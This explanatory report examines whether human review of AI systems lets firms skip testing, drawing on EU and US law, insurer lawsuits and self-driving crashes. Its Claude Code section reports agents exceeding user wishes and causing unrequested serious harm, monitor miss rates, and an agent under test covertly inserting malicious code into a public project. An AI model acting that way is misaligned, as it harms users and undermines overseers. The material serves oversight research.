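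Defendants in American product cases have long blamed human error, and Tschider argues that humans in the loop give them more opportunities to do so. Suppose an AI-guided insulin pump gives its user an overdose that costs her $100,000, and a jury in a negligence case puts 40 percent of the blame on her for missing a warning. In most states she recovers at most $60,000. In the few that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, she recovers nothing because she was partly at fault. Companies can also limit their liability by contract, and some now use contracts to make consumers supervise AI they can't understand.

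This would reduce the developer's incentive to invest, much as the liability shift does in De Chiara and colleagues' model. It could also keep internal test results hidden, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over, but a case that ends with the user's mistake may never get that far. However, Tschider's argument is only about what defendants can plead. Showing that firms add humans as shields would require evidence such as design documents or insurance terms that mention the legal benefit.

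### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its main testing duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the act, in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Article 6(3) then exempts a system from these duties if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes from the act. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

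1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider, meaning the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, can't exempt the system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This applies even if the provider puts a person at the end of the process and argues that she, rather than the system, determines the outcome. The exemption depends on the task the system is meant to perform. The human's role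 is relevant only as evidence that this task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

In a benefits office, a tool that gives officials references to the relevant legal provisions could be exempt, because it offers general information and doesn't evaluate anyone's case. A tool that recommends refusing a particular claim is not preparatory, even if an official has to approve every refusal. Similarly, software that sorts the documents in visa files into fixed folders could qualify, but not if it labels some of them "less useful," since the label may change what the official reads.

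The third condition is the only one under which human review itself can decide whether the duties apply. In the European Commission's example, officials finish their eligibility checks, the system flags decisions that differ from past ones, and a person then decides whether the differences matter. The review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the system must give the reviewer information about each discrepancy as well as a flag. But the provider classifies its own system, based on the use it intends. It could describe a thorough review in its instructions and sell the system to an agency where one official clears 300 flags a day. The guidelines don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, which would expose the difference between the review described and the one carried out.

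The exemption is also never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or reliability. This excludes most tools that score job applicants or borrowers, where human sign-off is common. Providers also cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would classify them as a whole if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

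A provider that qualifies is exempt from the duties on risk management, accuracy, documentation and effective human oversight. The oversight exemption is a little odd for systems that qualify under the third condition, since the quality of review justified exempting them. A general duty to support staff's understanding of AI still applies, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the act in July, weakened it. Employers must now take measures to develop AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

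The provider must also write down why the system is exempt, give that assessment to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in a public EU database. According to a legal briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and the Council reinstated it in a simpler form. The simpler form omits the short public summary of the provider's reasons. The entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, so researchers can count the systems for which providers claim the third one, but they won't be able to judge from the database whether the promised review is any good.

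There can be no evidence yet that any firm has added a human to use this exemption, because neither the exemption nor the duties it lifts will apply before December 2027. The guidelines are also still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) predicts that they will shape how companies and regulators classify systems.

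### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law has an exemption that depends more directly on the reviewer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but since 2016 federal law has excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on them. Software that meets all the conditions is not legally a device, so its maker doesn't need FDA clearance or approval before selling it and doesn't have to follow the FDA's rules on quality systems and injury reporting.

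The duties lifted here concern verification. Makers of many devices must give the FDA performance data before selling them. Under the exemption, the law relies instead on a doctor who is able to check the reasoning. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether doctors do check it, or how many bad recommendations they catch.

The condition gives developers a reason to make their software's reasoning visible, which is useful to a doctor who has time to read it. But the evidence that explanations help reviewers is mixed, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a well-written explanation that leaves doctors catching no more errors than before, or even fewer.

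In guidance from 2022, the FDA took automation bias into account and read the exemption narrowly. It excluded software for urgent decisions, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation. It also excluded software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 it relaxed the second exclusion, announcing that it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

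The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. AI that reads mammograms still counts as a device even if a radiologist checks every scan, so one of the most familiar forms of medical sign-off does not exempt the developer. Where the exemption does apply, a doctor was usually already involved. A developer can qualify without adding a human to the process, by explaining the software's output better or by leaving out a function such as image analysis. That makes it hard to tell avoidance from ordinary product design, and no study seems to have tried to separate them.

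### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest case of a human's role deciding whether an audit takes place. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but doesn't examine whether it picks good employees, so even full compliance would verify only part of what one would want to know.

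The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. If an employer gives 33 percent of the weight to an AI score, 33 percent to a recruiter's reading of the CV and 34 percent to an interview, it needs no audit because the interview counts for more than the score. The score could still decide which of two similar candidates gets the job. If the score counted for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, the employer would need an audit. The employer sets the weights, and applicants cannot see them.

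For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13. An employer may have posted nothing because it used no such tool, because it broke the law, or because it had decided that its recruiters' role put the tool outside the law. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applies, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

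Interviews in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) support the idea that the definition is part of the problem. Auditors and others who worked under the law said key terms were so unclear that vendors and employers interpreted them differently. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years.

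The missing audits don't prove that recruiters' sign-off replaced them. If the Comptroller's staff are right, many employers didn't comply, and they probably had little reason to bother with a legal workaround when the city was so unlikely to catch them. A regulator could ask employers that use scoring tools why they have no audit, request their weightings, and check whether any changed around July 2023. Colorado's presumption that a score influenced any decision made with it in view would put the burden of explanation on the employer from the start.

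### Laws that require both review and testing

Many laws don't lift duties when a human is involved. Canada's directive on automated decisions, one of the policies in Green's survey, covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so adding an official doesn't exempt a system. Federal agencies must test the data for bias before launch, and a human must also make the final decision in high-impact cases.

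The EU AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. The provider must run a risk management process, test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 14 separately requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In these cases sign-off is in addition to testing, and a provider that skipped the tests could not defend itself by pointing to the reviewer. This is the best reply to the claim that oversight rules relieve developers of responsibility.

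The reviewer might still affect how good the system has to be. The act sets no general accuracy figure, and the word "appropriate" lets a provider argue that a weaker system is acceptable because a person checks its output. But the act also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before they rely on other measures. An honest compliance team should therefore fix what it can before counting on a reviewer. However, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so a regulator may see the argument for a weaker system only after something has gone wrong.

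None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory and assessment bodies.

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
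| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The act's exemption for existing systems could affect testing more over the next few years than any exemption based on human review. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027, and doesn't significantly change the tool's design afterwards, never has to meet the act's accuracy and testing requirements for that tool, even if no recruiter approves its rankings.

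## Approval records, lawsuits and accidents from systems in use

Organisations rarely publish how many of an AI system's errors their reviewers catch, but many can count how often reviewers approve its decisions. A very high approval rate might mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, as critics tend to conclude, but a good system also deserves approval most of the time. The rate means little without a known number of errors to compare it with.

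### Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands

The best approval figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its original default mode it asks permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and the company's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

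A programmer who wants a bug fixed usually wants the agent to run the tests, so most requests should be approved. Suppose three programmers each review 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and each rejects 300.

| Programmer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 100 | 200 | 97% | 100% |
| Inattentive | 14 | 286 | 97% | 14% |
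| Rejects at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 3% |

An approval rate can only set an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. If 5 percent of a system's outputs are wrong and the reviewer approves 99 percent of all outputs, he catches at most a fifth of the errors.

To find out which row real users resemble, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, a lower catch rate than that of any group in the laboratory experiments described earlier. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses another AI model to judge each command blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

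Anthropic was about to make the automatic check its default, so it had a commercial reason to publish a figure that made human reviewers look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and programmers protecting their employer's database may well check more carefully. However, the commands in the test were meant to be obvious.

Humans blocked only 6 commands that the automatic check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone, so human approval adds very little once a decent automatic check is in place.

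Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. These percentages don't apply to sessions that weren't flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work. Still, serious harm did get past users on their own projects, although some of the harmful actions may have run under standing permissions the users had granted.

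Approval statistics generally miss actions covered by standing permissions, because those actions never trigger a request. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules let it run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

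Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't just approve whatever appears on the screen. This figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors, since a programmer may simply prefer another approach. A plan gives users something they can judge before the work starts.

Users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports, from a separate Anthropic study, that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. They may be using their attention better than someone who clicks through every request. Neither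 account gives the number of harmful actions that interruptions prevented.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more of the blame on the agents' design. Users have to do their own work while judging the safety of actions that the agent produces faster than they can read them. The paper argues that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users and give them almost none of the tools it requires. It also warns that if a developer trains its next model on users' approvals, careless approvals will be treated as evidence that the actions were acceptable, and the errors that reviewers miss will become harder to remove.

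Someone still has to watch an agent while it works, even if the current way of doing so is poor, and Mitchell and colleagues don't conclude that testing should replace the reviewer. Nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford.

Human review helped Anthropic test its automatic check. To measure how many real errors the check would miss, the company collected 52 cases in which the agent had exceeded what its user wanted, and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The user would have known whether they had consented. Anthropic therefore advises against substituting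 the check for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A critic could reply that Anthropic published its comparison of human and automatic review only when it was ready to stop relying on humans. By then, human review had been the default safeguard for more than a year, and users did not know how often it caught problems. This is weak evidence that sign-off postpones verification, because a company that launches an automatic safety check would be expected to test it anyway.

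Human review did stop a harmful change in July 2026. An agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI doesn't explain how the maintainer recognised the code, and it warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases it found. Refusing was also easier for the maintainer than it is for a Claude Code user, because turning down a stranger's contribution disrupts a project very little, whereas a programmer who refuses a command holds up her own work.

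### Health insurers and the promise of a doctor

Cigna, an American health insurer, has used a process called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis does not meet Cigna's policy for that procedure, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign off on a denial. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the news organisation ProPublica found the company took an average of 1.2 seconds to deny a claim, and that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 in a month. At that average speed, denying 60,000 claims would take 20 hours.

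A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have read the patient's file or exercised medical judgement, but the denial could still be correct under Cigna's rules. Cigna makes roughly this defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed together with the policyholders who are suing it. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on published research. If a policy settles whether a claim is covered, a longer review would rarely change the decision.

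The policyholders reply that Cigna promised them a doctor's decision. A doctor who opened the file might notice that a clerk had entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual need. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. He rejected Cigna's reading of its own plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the policyholders had stated a plausible claim, and has not yet decided whether the doctors' review was inadequate.

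A similar lawsuit in Minnesota is against UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict. The tool uses the records of about six million earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year, until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

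News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter explains that this figure, which comes from the lawsuit, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals may succeed because the patient supplied new documents.

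Broader figures give a more useful lower limit. Private plans under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals, so the insurers eventually reversed roughly one denial in ten. Many of these denials involved no AI, but they suggest that an insurer's internal review can let many questionable decisions through.

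UnitedHealth denies that anybody signs off on nH Predict's decisions, because on its account the tool doesn't make any. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it describes a process with two kinds of staff:

- About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates on which they review his stay.
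- About 122 doctors decide the cases that coordinators don't approve. UnitedHealth says that they assess each patient individually, under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

If this is accurate, requiring a doctor to agree before any patient loses coverage is a sensible way to prevent wrongful denials. The tool could still affect the outcome by changing when cases are reviewed. A patient whose case comes up on day 14 instead of day 21 has an extra chance of being denied, even if the doctor never sees the estimate.

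The coordinators may also have been under pressure. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the projected length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to each coordinator's average, she could still make exceptions, but she would have to offset a long stay with shorter ones. A coordinator working under that target would have the information to disagree with the tool but little freedom to do so.

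In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal documents (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. It is also unclear whether the earlier rate was too low or the later one too high.

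Neither lawsuit has produced a verdict, or even a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action on behalf of other policyholders.

| Case | Position in 2026 | Trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigna, California | Nearly 2.1 million pages of documents produced; arguments over class action run into 2027 | Set for 30 November 2027 |
| UnitedHealth, Minnesota | Exchange of evidence continues; dates under revision | Ready by about 6 December 2027 under the May timetable |

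The Cigna dates come from the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In the UnitedHealth case, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins set the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). But in September she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and told the parties to propose new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

Both cases are about whether the insurer kept a promise that clinicians would decide. If the policyholders win, nominal review will become more expensive for insurers that advertise a doctor's judgement. But an insurer could respond by giving its doctors more time, or by removing the promise from its documents, without measuring its algorithm's accuracy. The Minnesota court refused to make UnitedHealth disclose the data, rules and source code behind nH Predict, ruling that they weren't relevant to a claim about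 a broken promise.

So far, the cases are good evidence of a dispute over whether human sign-off protects people too weakly, but almost no evidence that it leads companies to skip testing. That could change, because UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. If the board skipped accuracy checks because doctors had the final say, those documents would give critics the direct evidence they currently lack. Minutes showing regular accuracy checks would weaken the critics' case.

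### Uber's safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

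| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time ignores her earlier movement when predicting her path |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency but holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alarm and begins to slow down |
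| 0.02 | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and it also gave the safety driver time to take control. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17.

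Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She repeatedly looked away from the road during the trip and looked back up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It therefore named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

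Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. Some months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The New York Times reported that in Arizona Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, or about 20 minutes of driving at 40 miles an hour. Not every intervention prevents a crash, but Uber should have known from its own override record that this software needed close supervision.

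Uber paid members of Herzberg's family under a settlement reached soon after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Vasquez, was the only person prosecuted. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there believed a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone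 out, but the light only indicated that the control system had sent the command to close it. Investigators still put much of the blame on operator error.

Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had no say in the braking delay, the reduced crew or the missing provision for pedestrians. But she could see the road and had a working brake pedal, and the NTSB thought braking would have helped. A reviewer can be negligent and still take blame that belongs to others, which creates moral hazard if the company counts on it.

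There is direct evidence that Uber tried to use safety drivers to avoid a testing rule. In December 2016, it put self-driving cars on the road in San Francisco without the permit that California required, arguing that cars with a supervising human did not count as autonomous. The permit would have obliged Uber to report crashes and, each year, how often drivers had to take over. California rejected the argument and revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had no such requirement.

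The braking design is also evidence of substitution. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber had disabled emergency manoeuvres to prevent erratic driving, and the driver was "relied on to intervene and take action". Here a human took the place of an engineering safeguard, which is closely related to the critics' claim but not identical to it.

The rest of Uber's conduct looks more like general carelessness. If Uber had skimped on testing because it trusted its safety drivers, it would have had good reason to check that they were paying attention, and it didn't do that either. After the crash it improved both the supervision and the technology. It put a second person back in the car, turned on the Volvo's emergency braking, and revised its own software. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from Tempe, it braked more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could probably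 have found the flaw earlier by having a dummy cross a closed track away from any crosswalk. But it could hardly have put that car on a public road without a safety driver, so it is rather artificial to ask whether Uber would have tested more carefully without one.

### Tesla's drivers

Uber paid and trained its safety drivers, while Tesla left its customers to supervise its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but Tesla instructs drivers, through manuals and on-screen warnings, to watch the road and stay ready to take over. For years, the car checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

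After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. Tesla cited human supervision as its reason for not adding this safeguard, answering that such limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver should have had time to react to. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

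These numbers show that drivers missed errors, but not how often drivers caught them, because a driver who takes over in time leaves no crash for the agency to count. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 potential crashes, the statistics would still record the remaining one as a failure of human supervision. The investigation led Tesla to recall about two million American cars in December 2023 for a software update that strengthened the checks on drivers' attention, although the company did not accept the agency's analysis. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update was sufficient.

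The driver's duty to supervise protected Tesla in court for a while. Two California juries found in its favour in 2023, one in a case over a driver's death. Also in California, a driver whose Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot, killing two people in another car, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

Tesla's defence that the driver alone was responsible failed in part in August 2025, in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was especially to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the automatic speed control. McGee admitted fault but testified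 that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake.

A federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

If Tesla paid only its 33 percent share, a safer design would save it 33 cents for every dollar of harm prevented. With punitive damages, the verdict costs Tesla about $1.88 per dollar of harm, compared with $1 if the jury had held it fully responsible and awarded no punitive damages. That should make a company reconsider relying on its customers' attention. But this is one verdict, and a manufacturer's expected costs also depend on the cases it wins or settles and on the victims who never sue.

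It is harder to say whether Tesla tested less because drivers were responsible. It gathered a great deal of data from its customers' cars, so human supervision did not stop it from studying how Autopilot performed. But companies testing self-driving cars in California had to publish how often drivers took over, and Tesla did not have to do so for customers using Autopilot, because the state's permit rules did not cover systems that need constant human supervision. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. This narrows the gap in public information, but the reports leave out errors that drivers caught.

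## Evidence on false reassurance from other fields of safety regulation

Hardly anyone has measured whether human sign-off leads organisations to test AI less, but researchers have studied similar responses to other safeguards for half a century. For example, they have asked whether drivers with seat belts take more risks and whether a mild climate policy lowers support for a stronger one. The answers differ widely between fields, and the differences help identify where AI sign-off is most likely to do damage.

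### Seat belts and risky driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several car safety features mandatory, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded by taking more risks. Speeding saves time, and drivers have less reason to slow down if a seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill them.

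Peltzman analysed trends in published death figures alongside economic and other variables. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), he concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, had offset the lives saved inside them. The result he was most confident of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He was more cautious about the mechanism, describing the evidence in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

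The break-even rule for human sign-off can also be used to calculate how many more crashes would cancel the benefit of seat belts. If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45 percent, as crash tests suggest, drivers would need to have 82 percent more crashes of the same severity to lose their whole benefit. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes leaves them worse off.

Later studies of belt laws found no such response. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction and found that belts reduce deaths overall, though by significantly less than the official estimate. It found no significant evidence that drivers compensate by driving less carefully. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data through 2019 instead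 of 1997. In states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5 to 9 percent.

If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, and in most of Anderson and colleagues' analyses they did not. However, three of the four analyses that gave more weight to populous states linked moving from a weaker belt law to a stronger one with more deaths outside the car. Some belted drivers may therefore take slightly more risks, but this looks very unlikely to cancel out the whole safety benefit of belts.

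The size of any partial offset is hard to measure. If a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 percent, and belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, deaths should fall by about 12 percent. If they fall by only 8 percent, drivers may have become less careful. But the people who obey the new law may also be safer drivers than those who still refuse, which would leave fewer deaths among them to prevent. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that most research on car safety can't separate these explanations. Crash tests leave out drivers' behaviour, and police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

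Maheshri and Winston also cite a 2006 study they wrote with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. The estimates therefore range from no detectable offset for seat belts to an apparently complete one for other equipment in the same cars. People who cite "the Peltzman effect" as proof that safeguards backfire are relying only on the studies that support their view.

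### Helmets, vaccines and masks

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that unnecessary use of medical masks could create a "false sense of security" and lead people to neglect hand-washing. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, looked at whether earlier protective measures had had this kind of effect. The most recent systematic reviews gave little support for it:

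- Cyclists and skiers who wore helmets did not appear to take more risks.
- In trials of drugs that prevent HIV infection, people who took the drugs had no significantly higher rates of other sexually transmitted infections.
- The few studies of circumcision to prevent HIV found little evidence of riskier behaviour.
- People vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, were less likely than others to have unprotected sex.

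Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials of masks that had also recorded hand-washing, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Mask wearers did not wash their hands less in any trial, and in two they reported washing more.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Three of the six mask trials also gave the mask wearers soap or sanitiser and told them to use it, so they are a poor test of whether masks alone lead people to neglect other precautions. The HIV trials that used a placebo have a similar problem, because participants who don't know whether they are taking the real drug have the same reason to feel protected in both groups. The estimates are also imprecise. The figure for bacterial infections combined is compatible with anything from a 3 percent fall to a 34 percent rise.

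Even so, none of these measures seems to have left the public worse off. Mantzari and colleagues accept that some people compensate, and that the evidence on driving is contested, but they think fear of risk compensation has done more harm than risk compensation itself, by delaying useful measures. Opposing competent human review of AI only because it might make developers careless would repeat that mistake. They also point out that one precaution can prompt another. A hospital that appoints doctors to check an AI may start recording its errors and then want to know why they happen.

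A nominal reviewer differs from a helmet in three ways. Helmets work well enough that cyclists would have to become much more reckless to cancel the benefit, whereas a small drop in testing can cancel the benefit of a reviewer who catches little. A cyclist who takes more risks mostly endangers himself, but less testing of an AI system can endanger other people. Cyclists also don't have to ride less carefully in order to buy a helmet, while an agency with a fixed safety budget may have to choose between hiring reviewers and paying for tests. Reviewers could therefore displace testing there even if everyone knew how much they catch.

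### A mild climate policy and support for a carbon tax

Critics of sign-off often also claim that a cheap, weak safeguard reduces political demand for an expensive, strong one. In 2019, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on this question. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the weak one was a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

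| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge on offer | Support for the tax with it |
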